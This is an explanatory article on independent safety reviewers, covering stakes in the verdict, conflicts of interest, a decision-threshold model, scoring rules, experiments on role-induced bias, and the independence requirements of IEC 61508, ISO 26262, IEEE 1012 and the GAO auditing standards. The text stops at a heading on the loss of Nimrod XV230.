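# Independent safety reviewers: technical competence and no stake in the verdict

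## What an independent safety reviewer is

An independent safety reviewer is a person, team or organisation that judges whether a system is safe enough for its intended use, has the technical competence to do so, and has nothing to gain or lose from giving one verdict rather than another. The system may be a railway signalling installation, a military aircraft, a dam or an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Engineers and regulators more often apply a simpler test, organisational separation, which can give a different answer about the same person. They count a reviewer as independent if the reviewer belongs to a different team, department or company from the people who built the system.

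Independent safety reviewing is an established job. The ISA Working Group, supported by four British engineering and computing societies, reported in its 2011 guide *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* that the UK railway industry required an independent assessor for work on safety-critical systems and that British defence standards recommended one. The usual job titles are "assessor" and "auditor", and "reviewer" covers both.

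### The stages of a safety review

A review begins with a claim made by someone else. Suppose a manufacturer has built new signalling software for a railway. Before trains run on it, the manufacturer has to persuade the railway that the software is safe. Manufacturers in hazardous industries usually do this with a safety case. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that the system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. A safety case for running the software on a rural branch line therefore doesn't cover a busy main line, where the same software may not be safe.

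The evidence can include test results, analyses, records of earlier use and expert judgement, and the argument connects it to the claim. The ministry ranks arguments highest when their conclusion follows deductively from the evidence, lower when they extrapolate beyond it, and lowest when they rest on expert testimony or customary practice. A full safety case may run from a few pages to the enormous file behind a nuclear licence, so the developer or its customer also produces a summary, the safety case report, which is the document people sign.

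The reviewer then checks whether the safety requirements are right for the planned use and whether the system meets them. People forget the first check more easily. Signalling software can satisfy every written requirement and still send two trains onto one track if nobody wrote down the requirement that would have prevented it.

The reviewer learns the scope and context, plans the assessment, gathers evidence, forms a judgement and deals with whatever follows from it. Checking that people followed procedure is a fairly small share of the work of gathering evidence, according to Froome's *New MoD ISA Guidelines*, a set of slides on guidance for British defence projects. The rest is close reading of selected documents and the reviewer's own analysis. If the manufacturer reports that the software passed a test, the reviewer may examine what the test was for and whether the test rig resembled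 a real railway, and may watch the test. How closely the reviewer investigates depends on how bad the hazard is.

The review ends with a verdict, which in its simplest form is approve, reject or evidence insufficient. "Evidence insufficient" means that the developer has not shown the system to be safe, which leaves open whether it is dangerous. Verdicts in real reports are more varied. In *Functional Safety Assessments*, Armitage writes that an assessor may sort a product's departures from a technical standard into acceptance, qualified acceptance and rejection. The UK Ministry of Defence lets a project pass a milestone with caveats, such as a limit on how crews may use the equipment, while some safety information is still missing. It also states that "not safe enough" is a valid conclusion for a safety case.

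An independent safety reviewer gives an opinion, and the people who rely on it make the decisions. They may include a buyer who wants to know whether a contractor's product is safe, a supplier who wants to reassure a customer, a regulator, or the developer's own managers. In Froome's slides, the auditor has no executive authority, so the defence project team keeps full responsibility for safety and may overrule a recommendation if it records a robust justification. Under the ministry's 2024 procedure, the "duty holder", the person accountable for operating the equipment, makes the final decision on whether to use it when its safety case has not been made. How useful the reviewer's opinion is depends on whether people who often cannot check the system themselves have good reason to believe it.

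Independent review of AI follows the same pattern, but less of it is settled. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, proposed that an audit should establish whether an AI system is fit for its purpose and performs as its developer claims, and whether the developer has reduced the risks far enough. The agency found companies' internal evaluations more mature at that time than independent ones, but judged them unlikely to be sufficient, since a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. It also noted a disagreement about verdicts. One contributor wanted audits to stay close to a yes-or-no answer, because auditors might be liable for false assurance. Without agreed standards, though, an auditor may have to weigh many factors, and readers can then learn little from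 the verdict unless the auditor discloses the scope and method.

### The two parts of the definition

A technically competent reviewer can judge a system's hazards and evidence independently, without relying on the developer's analysis. The competence needed depends on the system, so an expert on railway brakes may be unable to assess signalling software. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) accordingly ties the competence an assessor needs to the system and its application. The group doubts that one person could know enough to assess a complex system alone, so it allows a team to be competent collectively.

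The other part, "nothing to gain or lose from giving one verdict rather than another", needs more care, because nearly every reviewer gains something from reviewing. A salary or a fee is not in itself a stake in the verdict. A stake exists where the reviewer does better after one verdict than after another, and for money the size of it is a subtraction:

stake = expected gain after approval − expected gain after rejection

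In an invented example, a consultant receives £40,000 for a review whatever she concludes, so the fee gives her no stake in the verdict. But she also hopes for a further contract worth £200,000 to her, and puts her chance of getting it at 70% if she approves the system and 20% if she rejects it. That difference of 50 percentage points gives her a £100,000 stake in approving, even though her present contract doesn't mention it.

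An assessor's contract can create a direct stake in the verdict. In its *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015), the ISA Working Group rules out making an assessor's payment depend on the client accepting the report's conclusions, because such terms push the assessor towards the conclusions the client wants. It also rules out penalties for taking a safety concern to higher management.

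A stake in the verdict can also be non-financial. An assessor who tells the designers how to fix a hazard will later have to judge that fix, and so has what the ISA Working Group, quoting guidelines for defence projects, calls "an interest in the success of the advice". The group therefore permits general advice that an assessor would give to any similar project, but warns against telling designers which option to choose or how to mitigate a particular hazard.

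A stake in the verdict is also called an outcome-linked incentive, where "outcome" means the verdict of the review, not whether a train later crashes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, uses the word this way in *Updating Government Auditing Standards* when it explains that auditors should have no personal interest in an audit outcome. Its example is an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme for small businesses, who should not audit that programme. The definition does allow accuracy-linked incentives, which depend on whether the verdict was right. For example, a reviewer may stand to lose her licence if she approves something dangerous.

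Technical competence does not make up for a stake in the verdict, and having no stake does not make up for a lack of competence. A disinterested reviewer who cannot follow the analysis has to take the developer's word for it. Accountants have long worried about experts who have a stake. Cook (1950), writing about auditors whom company managers hire and fire, warned that an accountant may lack independence despite the highest professional qualifications. The auditing standard *Independence* (1972) made impartiality a condition of dependable findings, however excellent the auditor might be in other respects. The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, has since superseded that standard.

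Most professional bodies use "independence" to mean only having no stake in the verdict, and list competence as a separate requirement. Froome's slides come closer to the two-part definition, describing an independent auditor as someone able to give an expert, professional opinion "without vulnerability to commercial, project or other pressure".

### Conflict of interest

A stake in the verdict is one kind of conflict of interest, a term that people often hear as an accusation. In 2009, a US Institute of Medicine committee studying the ties between doctors, researchers and drug companies tried to correct this. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, published by the National Academies, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action on a primary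 interest.

A safety reviewer's primary interest is a sound judgement of the system. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues. Most of these are legitimate aims, and the committee objected to them only where they outweigh the primary interest. It thought rules could reasonably concentrate on money because money is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more than ambition does. It also cited research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions, and that people may not be aware of the influence.

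Because the definition refers to "circumstances", a conflict exists whether or not it has influenced anyone. The consultant with the £200,000 contract in view has a conflict of interest because of her situation, even if she is scrupulously honest.

She might reply that people should look at her record instead, but the committee's answer was that outsiders can seldom establish a professional's motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. She might then ask them to judge the verdict on its merits, but many of the people it affects cannot do so, and others may be able to only after the damage has occurred. This second difficulty is especially serious in safety work, where the proof that an approval was wrong may be an accident. It is less serious where another competent reviewer can repeat the analysis in time.

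A reviewer can face a hard choice without having a conflict of interest. Suppose a reviewer of ambulance radios knows that a faulty radio could lead to deaths, and that a delay in replacing the old ones could too. The committee would class this as a conflict of obligation, since either concern could fairly come first and neither is a private benefit to her.

The committee's definition is also more lenient than the two-part one. It covers only *undue* influence, which the committee left to judgement in context, whereas the two-part definition requires the reviewer to have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict. Hardly anyone meets the two-part definition if it is taken literally, because almost every reviewer cares a little about what the developer's engineers will think of her. It makes more sense as a standard to measure reviewers against than as a requirement they must meet in full.

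### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

Auditors distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. NASBA's *Uniform Independence Definition Discussion Paper* (2011), from the association of US state accountancy boards, includes the International Federation of Accountants' definitions of both. Independence of mind means being able to express a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances that would lead a sensible outsider to doubt that the person has independence of mind. IESBA's *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2012), from the profession's international ethics board, describes that outsider as a "reasonable and informed third party" who weighs the facts available at the time. English chartered accountants must still apply this test under ICAEW's *Code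 of Ethics* (2026).

Appearance matters for more than public relations, because people can inspect the terms of a reviewer's contract but not the reviewer's state of mind. According to Cook, even reviewers cannot reliably judge their own state of mind, because the most dangerous influences are those the accountant does not notice. The National Academies committee went further and criticised policies that contrast "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, because the contrast suggests that no real conflict exists until somebody gives way to it.

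The no-stake part of the definition concerns who pays the reviewer, who can dismiss her and what she has said before, much of which an outsider can find out. It does not guarantee an independent mind, because a reviewer with no stake may still admire the designers or have decided years ago that the technology is a menace.

### Organisational separation, the rival test

Organisational separation is even easier to check, often from an organisation chart alone. NASA used it for the space shuttle's software in the early 1990s. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies report, reproduces a description of such a review from NASA's safety office, in which the reviewing organisation neither develops nor acquires the software. The description does not address what the reviewers stand to gain.

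Engineering standards require more separation for more dangerous systems, and the ISA Working Group accepts an independent person, department or organisation. Froome's slides recommend an outside organisation, even though they define independence by freedom from pressure. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026), part of a defence safety manual, an auditor should be independent of the activity under audit "whenever possible", but free from bias and conflict of interest "in all circumstances".

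Suppose two people who understand a new train's braking software equally well could review it. One is an outside consultant who has never been on the train maker's staff, but the company chose her, pays her, and will decide whether to renew the contract that brings in half her income. The other is an engineer on the company's staff who did not work on the software. Her salary stays the same whatever she concludes, and the company cannot dismiss, demote or move her because of a verdict. The consultant is more independent if independence means organisational separation, but the engineer may be if it means having no stake in the verdict. That depends on whether her protections hold when someone senior is angry with her, and whether friendships with the designers have given her something else to lose.

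## How a stake in the verdict changes the verdict

A consultant with a £100,000 stake in approving a system may still reject it because she fears that it will kill someone and that a court will hold her responsible. Whether that fear outweighs the money depends largely on how dangerous she thinks the system is. A small model with made-up numbers shows how.

### The approval threshold

Suppose a reviewer has studied the evidence and believes that the system is unsafe with probability p. She must approve or reject it, and "evidence insufficient" counts as a rejection because it keeps the system out of use. She loses A if she approves an unsafe system and R if she rejects a safe one. She also gains b from approving, whether or not the system is safe.

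A and R are incentives tied to accuracy and might stand for a lawsuit, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The amount b is the reviewer's stake in the verdict.

If she approves, she gains b and runs a risk p of losing A, so her expected payoff is b − pA. If she rejects, she runs a risk 1 − p of losing R, so her expected payoff is −(1 − p)R. Approval is the better choice for her when

b − pA > −(1 − p)R

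which rearranges to

approve when p < (R + b) / (A + R)

Let A be 9 and R be 1, so that approving an unsafe system is nine times as bad for her as rejecting a safe one. With no stake, her threshold is 0.1, and she approves a system only if she thinks it is less than 10% likely to be unsafe. A stake of 1 raises the threshold to 0.2, and a stake of 2 to 0.3. At a stake of 9 the threshold reaches 1, and she approves any system unless she is certain it is unsafe.

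If a reviewer thinks a system is 15% likely to be unsafe and has no stake in the verdict, approving it has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so she rejects it. A stake of 1 in approval reduces the net expected loss of approving to 0.35, so she approves the system even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

A stake of 1 does not change most of her verdicts. She still approves a system she thinks is 2% likely to be unsafe and rejects one she thinks is 60% likely to be unsafe. Her verdict changes only for systems she places between 10% and 20%. This is one reason a long record of sensible verdicts is poor evidence that a stake has had no effect.

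The effect of a stake depends only on its size relative to A + R. If A were 90 and R were 10, a stake of 1 would move the threshold only from 0.10 to 0.11. If A were 0.9 and R were 0.1, the same stake would make her approve everything.

Small stakes may change only the close calls, where a mistake does little harm, if the reviewer's losses are in proportion to everyone else's. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proves a result of this kind about experts who advise a decision maker. An expert is most tempted to misreport near the point where the decision maker would switch from one option to the other, and where the decision maker is therefore almost indifferent between them. In the example above, wrongly approving the 15% system adds only 0.5 to the expected loss. But the reviewer's losses can be much smaller than other people's. A consultant who approves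 faulty signalling may lose her firm, while the passengers may lose their lives, so a stake that is large for her can be trivial beside the harm it causes.

### Weak evidence and small stakes

Technical competence enters the model through p. Suppose that 20 of every 100 systems sent for review are unsafe, and that the reviewer has a test that gives either a warning or an all-clear. A strong test, one that is right 90% of the time on safe and unsafe systems alike, gives a warning for 18 of the 20 unsafe systems and 8 of the 80 safe ones. A system with a warning therefore has a probability of 18/26, or 0.69, of being unsafe. The reviewer would approve it only if her stake exceeded about 5.9.

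A less competent reviewer might have a test that is right only 60% of the time. It warns about 12 of the unsafe systems and 32 of the safe ones. After a warning, the probability p that the system is unsafe is only 12/44, or about 0.27, so any stake above about 1.7 is enough to make the reviewer approve it.

| Test and result | Probability that the system is unsafe | Verdict with no stake | Stake that reverses the verdict |
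|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test, warning | 0.69 | Reject | Above 5.9 |
| Strong test, all-clear | 0.03 | Approve | Below −0.7 |
| Weak test, warning | 0.27 | Reject | Above 1.7 |
| Weak test, all-clear | 0.14 | Reject | Above 0.4 |

With no stake, the reviewer with the weak test rejects every system, even those her test clears, because their 14% risk is still above her 10% threshold. Her test is too weak to support an approval, so the accurate verdict would be "evidence insufficient". With a stake of 2, she approves every system, including the 44 with warnings. The same stake doesn't change any of the verdicts from the reviewer with the strong test.

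A smaller stake is enough to decide the verdict when the evidence is weaker. Competence gives only limited protection, since a stake of 6 would lead even the reviewer with the strong test to approve all 20 unsafe systems. An expert can also have weak evidence, for example because the developer has refused to hand over the test data.

### A stake in rejection

The stake b can be negative, as when a reviewer works for a rival manufacturer or has built a career on warning the public about the technology. If b is −0.5, her threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and she rejects systems that a reviewer with no stake would pass. Positive and negative stakes of the same size shift the threshold by the same amount in opposite directions.

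With these values of A and R, it takes a smaller stake to guarantee rejection than to guarantee approval, because the threshold starts so near zero. A b of −1 makes her reject everything, whereas only a b of 9 would make her approve everything. Rejecting a safe system can do harm, for example by keeping failing equipment in service when the new signalling software is safe. Setting R at 1 partly reflects the view that such errors are harmless.

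### Why a reviewer needs some incentives

If a reviewer had no incentives at all, so that A, R and b were all zero, both verdicts would be worth the same to her whatever she believed. She would then have no reason to study the system if doing so took any effort. People sometimes say that reviewers should have no incentives, and taken literally, that would create this problem.

The model can be used to calculate how much effort a test is worth to a reviewer. When A is 9, R is 1 and she has no stake, a reviewer who runs no test rejects every system. Because 80% of the systems are safe, her expected loss is 0.8 per system. If she runs the strong test, she wrongly approves 2% of systems, losing 9 on each, and wrongly rejects 8%, losing 1 on each, so her expected loss falls to 0.26. The test is therefore worth up to 0.54 of effort per system to her. That value falls to zero if A and R do. A large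 enough stake has the same effect, because a reviewer who will approve the system whatever the result gains nothing by running the test.

The requirement to have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict applies only to b. A good reviewer should still have a good deal to lose from being wrong, whether she approves an unsafe system or rejects a safe one. A is the loss she faces for the first error, since she could lose her licence. But if nobody ever finds out about the second, R is zero, and in the model she rejects any system she has the slightest doubt about.

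### Scoring rules

A scoring rule ties incentives to accuracy more exactly. The reviewer reports a probability, and a formula sets her reward or penalty after the outcome is known. Statisticians call the rule "proper" if she expects to do best by reporting the probability she believes. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to obtain experts' judgements in numerical form, quotes an earlier account in which the purpose of such rules is to encourage careful and honest assessments.

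The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, is a simple example. If the reviewer reports a probability q that the system is unsafe, her penalty is (1 − q)² if it proves unsafe and q² if it proves safe. Suppose she believes that the probability is 0.3. Her expected penalty for each of three possible reports is

- report 0.1: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25
- report 0.3: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
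- report 0.5: 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.25

An honest report has the lowest expected penalty, which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term comes from misreporting and is zero only when her report, q, equals her belief, p. The first term comes from her uncertainty, which better evidence reduces. If 20% of systems are unsafe, a reviewer who runs no test and reports 0.2 every time has an average penalty of 0.16. The strong test cuts this to about 0.075 and the weak test only to about 0.156, so under the Brier score she gains very little from acquiring a test unless it is a good one.

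Proper scoring rules all reward honesty, but they differ in how strongly they reward effort. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) examines which rule best motivates an expert to do the work of gathering information. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that quadratic rules, such as the Brier score, are optimal under some conditions and logarithmic rules under others. Designers of scoring rules also usually assume that the expert cares only about her average payoff. A reviewer who fears a large penalty may hedge by reporting an estimate nearer the middle.

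A reviewer with a stake in the verdict can still gain by misreporting under a proper scoring rule. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and asks a forecaster who is related to the owner of the indoor venue and so has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. Suppose, similarly, that a safety reviewer is scored with the Brier score and the client approves any system with a reported risk of 0.1 or less. If she believes the risk is 0.3, reporting 0.1 adds only 0.04 to her expected penalty, so she does better by misreporting if approval is worth more than 0.04 to her. If she believes the risk is 0.12, reporting 0.1 adds only 0.0004.

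Boutilier shows that the decision maker can repair the rule by deducting from the expert's payment whatever she gains from the decision, but this requires knowing her stake exactly. If the decision maker knows each possible gain only to within a range of width δ, she may still gain up to 2δ by misreporting. Few clients could put a price on a consultant's hopes of future work or her friendship with the designers, so removing the stake is usually more practical than correcting for it.

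Safety reviewers are also hard to score because a rejected system never goes into service, so nobody learns whether it would have caused an accident. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule does not ensure truthful reports when people see only the result of the option they chose. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several ways around this. One is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, but a railway that did this would sometimes run trains on software the reviewer had called unsafe. Another is to score the report against a substitute outcome. For example, a second team could test rejected software on a rig, and the railway could score the reviewer against the team's findings. That would be more acceptable, though the score would be only as good as the second team's tests.

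### Experiments on biased judgement

In the threshold model, the reviewer first forms an honest belief about the system and then weighs her own interests. If people judged this way, a conscientious professional could ignore her stake and act as if b were zero. Experiments give reason to doubt this, because people's interests and loyalties can alter the belief itself. If a reviewer's wishes lower her estimate of the risk from 0.15 to 0.08, she approves a system she should have rejected and sincerely believes that she has followed the evidence.

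Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The client was imaginary and could neither reward nor dismiss them. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction.

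The auditors' cases had no agreed right answers, so the result cannot show which group was nearer the truth. A second experiment by Moore and colleagues had a benchmark, an expert panel's valuation of an invented company at $14 million. The researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and gave everyone the same information about the company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers private valuations. The researchers told them to be as impartial as they could and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the panel's figure. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

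The agents knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, but their average was $3.6 million above the experts' (the paper's text gives $2.9 million, which does not match the averages it reports). Buyers' agents thought their valuations were about $0.1 million too low, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts'.

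Some of the agents received a fixed $9, while others earned more if their client got a good price or gave them further business. The type of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations. Even agents on a fixed fee leaned towards their clients, though they had no financial stake in a high or low figure. This is evidence that a flat fee isn't enough to make a reviewer impartial, but it is much weaker evidence that money doesn't matter. Each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did report more truthfully after a reform that included changes to their pay.

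The agents had also argued for one side before they gave their private valuations, and may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had said. They most resemble a reviewer who has advised the developer and must then judge the result. A reviewer who has never taken a side may be less affected.

Being assigned a side can quickly bias a person's judgement. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 students at two US law schools to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or serve as justices in a mock Supreme Court case. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the justices. Most of the students had learned their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. Forensic experts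 have also leaned towards the side they believed had hired them.

The effect varies a good deal from study to study. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated a well-known 1995 experiment in which people bargained over a lawsuit, some learning which side they were on before they read the file and others only afterwards. Those who learned their side first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and one of the statistical analyses favoured no effect. Complicated material may increase the bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that negotiators' views of a fair outcome were more self-serving when they had more background information about the dispute. A large safety case also gives a reviewer plenty of material from which to pick what suits her, although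 the experiment did not test safety reviewers.

### Whether honest professionals can set a stake aside

These experiments do not show that professionals are dishonest, or even that most of them are biased. The auditors rejected the proposed accounting in roughly three-quarters of cases, whoever had supposedly hired them. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 percentage points could arise even if 70% of the students were completely unbiased. But no one, including the reviewer, can tell from a single verdict whether she is unbiased.

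To correct for her stake, a reviewer would also have to know how much it had shifted her judgment, and the agents in the valuation experiment did not. Warnings seem to help little. Spamann reminded some of the students that they should now answer as neutral observers, and the gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference well within chance. Heavier penalties may not help much either. Moore and colleagues argue that penalties can deter deliberate corruption but do little about a bias that people don't notice, particularly when punishment is distant and unlikely while the client is close at hand. Other researchers have argued that the threat of prosecution or a lawsuit is enough to keep auditors honest. The experiment doesn't settle this, because participants were offered a $3 bonus for accuracy but, as Moore and colleagues concede, faced neither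 threat.

Cook had already warned that accountants fail to notice the most dangerous influences on them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls its theory of this failure "moral seduction". So when a professional sincerely says she has set her stake aside, that is weak evidence that she has.

Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case reduced the bias in one experiment. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27-page file on a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident, and rewarded them for correctly predicting what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by an average of $21,783. When the students were first asked to list their own weaknesses, the gap fell to $4,676. In the same researchers' earlier work, telling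 people about the bias had made no difference, because people expected their opponents to be biased and thought themselves immune.

A safety reviewer could use the same exercise by writing down how the system might fail before she approves it, or why it might be safe before she rejects it. Nobody in the lawsuit experiment was a practising engineer or had a career at risk, so it is uncertain how much this would help her. The exercise would also not change b, so a reviewer with a perfectly accurate belief about the risk could still be better off approving the system.

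## What organisational separation secures and what it leaves open

Clients can seldom measure a reviewer's stake in the verdict, and even the reviewer can seldom be sure of having set it aside. Engineering standards mostly regulate how far the reviewer sits from the people who built the system, which is easier to see. This distance helps, partly for reasons unrelated to incentives, since a newcomer notices mistakes that the designers have stopped seeing.

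### Person, department and organisation in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic equipment that performs safety functions, such as a system that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too high. Its publisher is the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), defines three degrees of separation:

- An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them.
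- An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities.
- An independent organisation is separate from the responsible organisations "by management and other resources".

The separation required rises with the safety integrity level (SIL), a number from 1 to 4 that expresses how reliably the safety function must work. For a function that the plant needs only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 means that it may fail up to one time in ten. At SIL 4 it must fail less than one time in 10,000. For reviews of the design and software, the tables in IEC (1997) set these minimum levels:

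| Safety integrity level | Who may carry out the assessment |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person or department, depending on the project |
| 3 | Independent department or organisation, depending on the project |
| 4 | Independent organisation |

Where the table leaves a choice, greater separation is more appropriate if the company has little experience of similar designs, the design is complex or not standardised, or the design or its technology is new. A parallel table covers the rest of the system's life, from the first concept to decommissioning, and bases the required independence on the possible harm instead of the SIL. An independent person is enough where the worst consequence is a minor injury, but an independent organisation is required where very many people could die. A table reproduced by Armitage shows that the 2010 edition, which is still in force,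 grades assessors in a similar way.

Under a note in the draft, a firm's own safety specialists can count as an "independent organisation" if their management and resources are separate from those of the main development. A small firm with no separate department may need to hire outsiders.

None of the three definitions refers to the reviewer's pay, promotion or future contracts. Separate management comes closest, since it should stop the project head from writing the reviewer's annual appraisal. But an assessor whose bonus depends on the launch date could still count as an independent person, and a consultant hoping for a £200,000 follow-on contract could belong to an independent organisation.

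The IEC is revising the standard. A draft of the third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), puts the levels of independence in a binding annex, with separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. *Standards Development*, a page by the British industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

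### Release authority in ISO 26262

Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, which rates hazards from A, the least demanding, to D. It has four levels of independence for the people who check safety work:

- **I0:** the company should carry out the check, and if it does, the checker must not be the person who produced the work.
- **I1:** the company must carry out the check, again with a different person.
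- **I2:** the checker must also come from outside the team and report to a different immediate superior.
- **I3:** the checker must be independent of the department that produced the work in management, resources and release authority.

In the 2018 edition, an overall safety assessment requires I3 for a system rated D and I2 for one rated C. For one rated B, the assessment is only recommended, at I0. The review of the initial hazard analysis requires I3 whatever the rating. This is sensible because the hazard analysis produces the rating, so a mistake there could lower the standard for all the later checks.

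Release authority is the power to decide that a product may go into production. A manager who holds it may also have to meet a launch date, which gives her a stake in the reviewer's verdict. I3 keeps the reviewer independent of that authority, which comes closer to removing a stake in the verdict than anything in IEC 61508's definitions. It doesn't remove the stake completely, because the reviewer may still work for the carmaker and have a bonus that depends on its sales.

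The four levels do not cover the reviewer's pay, promotion or future contracts. An advisory annex lists a reward system that favours cost and schedule over safety as a sign of a poor safety culture, but that sign concerns the company as a whole, and the annex sets no terms for the reviewer.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence in IEEE 1012

IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sorts independence by kind instead of by distance. It covers independent verification and validation, in which a separate team checks that software matches its specification and does what its users need. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) reproduces the three kinds in the 1998 edition.

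Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem. The National Academies committee that studied the space shuttle's software added that reviewers should have their own test and analysis tools where practical. A fault in a shared simulator, for example, could hide the same error from both developers and reviewers.

Under managerial independence, an organisation outside both the development team and the programme's management carries out the review. The reviewers choose what to examine, which methods to use and when to do the work. They can also send their findings to the programme's managers without the developers' approval.

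Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget. Otherwise a project running over budget could take the reviewers' money before they finished.

"Financial independence" mostly concerns this budget rather than freedom from a stake in the verdict. The standard's reference to "adverse financial pressures or influences" could arguably cover a hint about next year's contract. But the three requirements include no specific rule on reviewers' pay or promotion, or on whether their firm may seek more work from the same client.

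NASA has adopted almost the same three requirements, but *IV&V Surveillance*, a page in its software handbook, notes that on some projects the contractor developing the software may choose the company that reviews it. The reviewer then works under contract to the developer instead of NASA, which makes it harder for NASA to learn what the review has found. To address this, NASA uses a surveillance team that attends meetings and reads the reviewer's plans and reports, but does not usually analyse the software. The team can more easily find out whether findings reach NASA than whether the reviewer softened them.

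The National Academies committee described four arrangements in use in the early 1990s, and only the strictest, "classical" review, had all three kinds of independence. In a "modified" review, a separate company checks the software but is directed and paid by the same organisation as the developers. An "internal" team belongs to the developer but reports to different managers. An "embedded" team works beside the developers under the same management, so its independence depends entirely on its members' diligence and integrity. The committee's example of classical review was the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and another reviewed it, so even the strictest arrangement can have the same ultimate employer on both sides.

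### The benefits and costs of separation

The case for separation rests partly on evidence that separate reviewers find errors sooner. Arthur and Nance report an earlier study by Arthur and others in which a project with independent review found errors a full stage earlier and halved the effort needed to remove them. Another study, from 1981, reported that 50% to 89% of errors were found before development testing. Estimates put the price of independent review at about 10% to 18% of development costs, but finding errors early may recover some or all of this expense.

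These studies do not establish how much of the benefit comes from separation itself. Arthur and Nance introduce them as comparisons with projects that had no independent review, where any additional team might have helped. They also describe Arthur's study as comparing two projects that both had reviewers, but only one project's reviewers were independent. That is a better test, but two projects can differ in many other ways. Neither study measured whether reviewers with a stake in the verdict were more willing to approve unsafe software.

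Separation also slows communication. US Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that the further reviewers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to get back to the developers. Internal reviewers already know the system, which saves time and money, but the committee warned that they face pressure from colleagues and may share the developers' blind spots.

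### The GAO's seven threats to independence

Auditors have a broader list of threats to independence. The GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, which American auditors call the Yellow Book, names seven. Auditors must identify the threats in each engagement, judge how serious they are and apply safeguards. If no safeguard is sufficient, the auditors cannot count as independent.

The GAO wrote the list for audits of public bodies and programmes. The table below applies it to safety reviewers, and its last column is an inference from the GAO's definitions.

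| Threat | Form it could take in a safety review | Effect of using an outside company |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The reviewer's place in the organisation limits what she can examine or report | Removes it |
| Management participation | She takes decisions that belong to the developer's managers | Removes it, unless she takes such decisions as a consultant |
| Self-review | She judges work that she designed or advised on | Removes it only if the company has not advised the developer |
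| Undue influence | Someone outside the review team presses her to change her findings | Ends direct orders but leaves pressure from the client |
| Familiarity | She has a close or long relationship with the people under review | Reduces it at first, though it can grow over a long contract |
| Self-interest | She gains or loses according to the verdict | Leaves it, and may increase it |
| Bias | Her political or other convictions make her favour or oppose the technology | Leaves it |

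Organisational separation reliably removes only the structural threat. The self-interest threat can even get worse if the outside company needs the developer to hire it again.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

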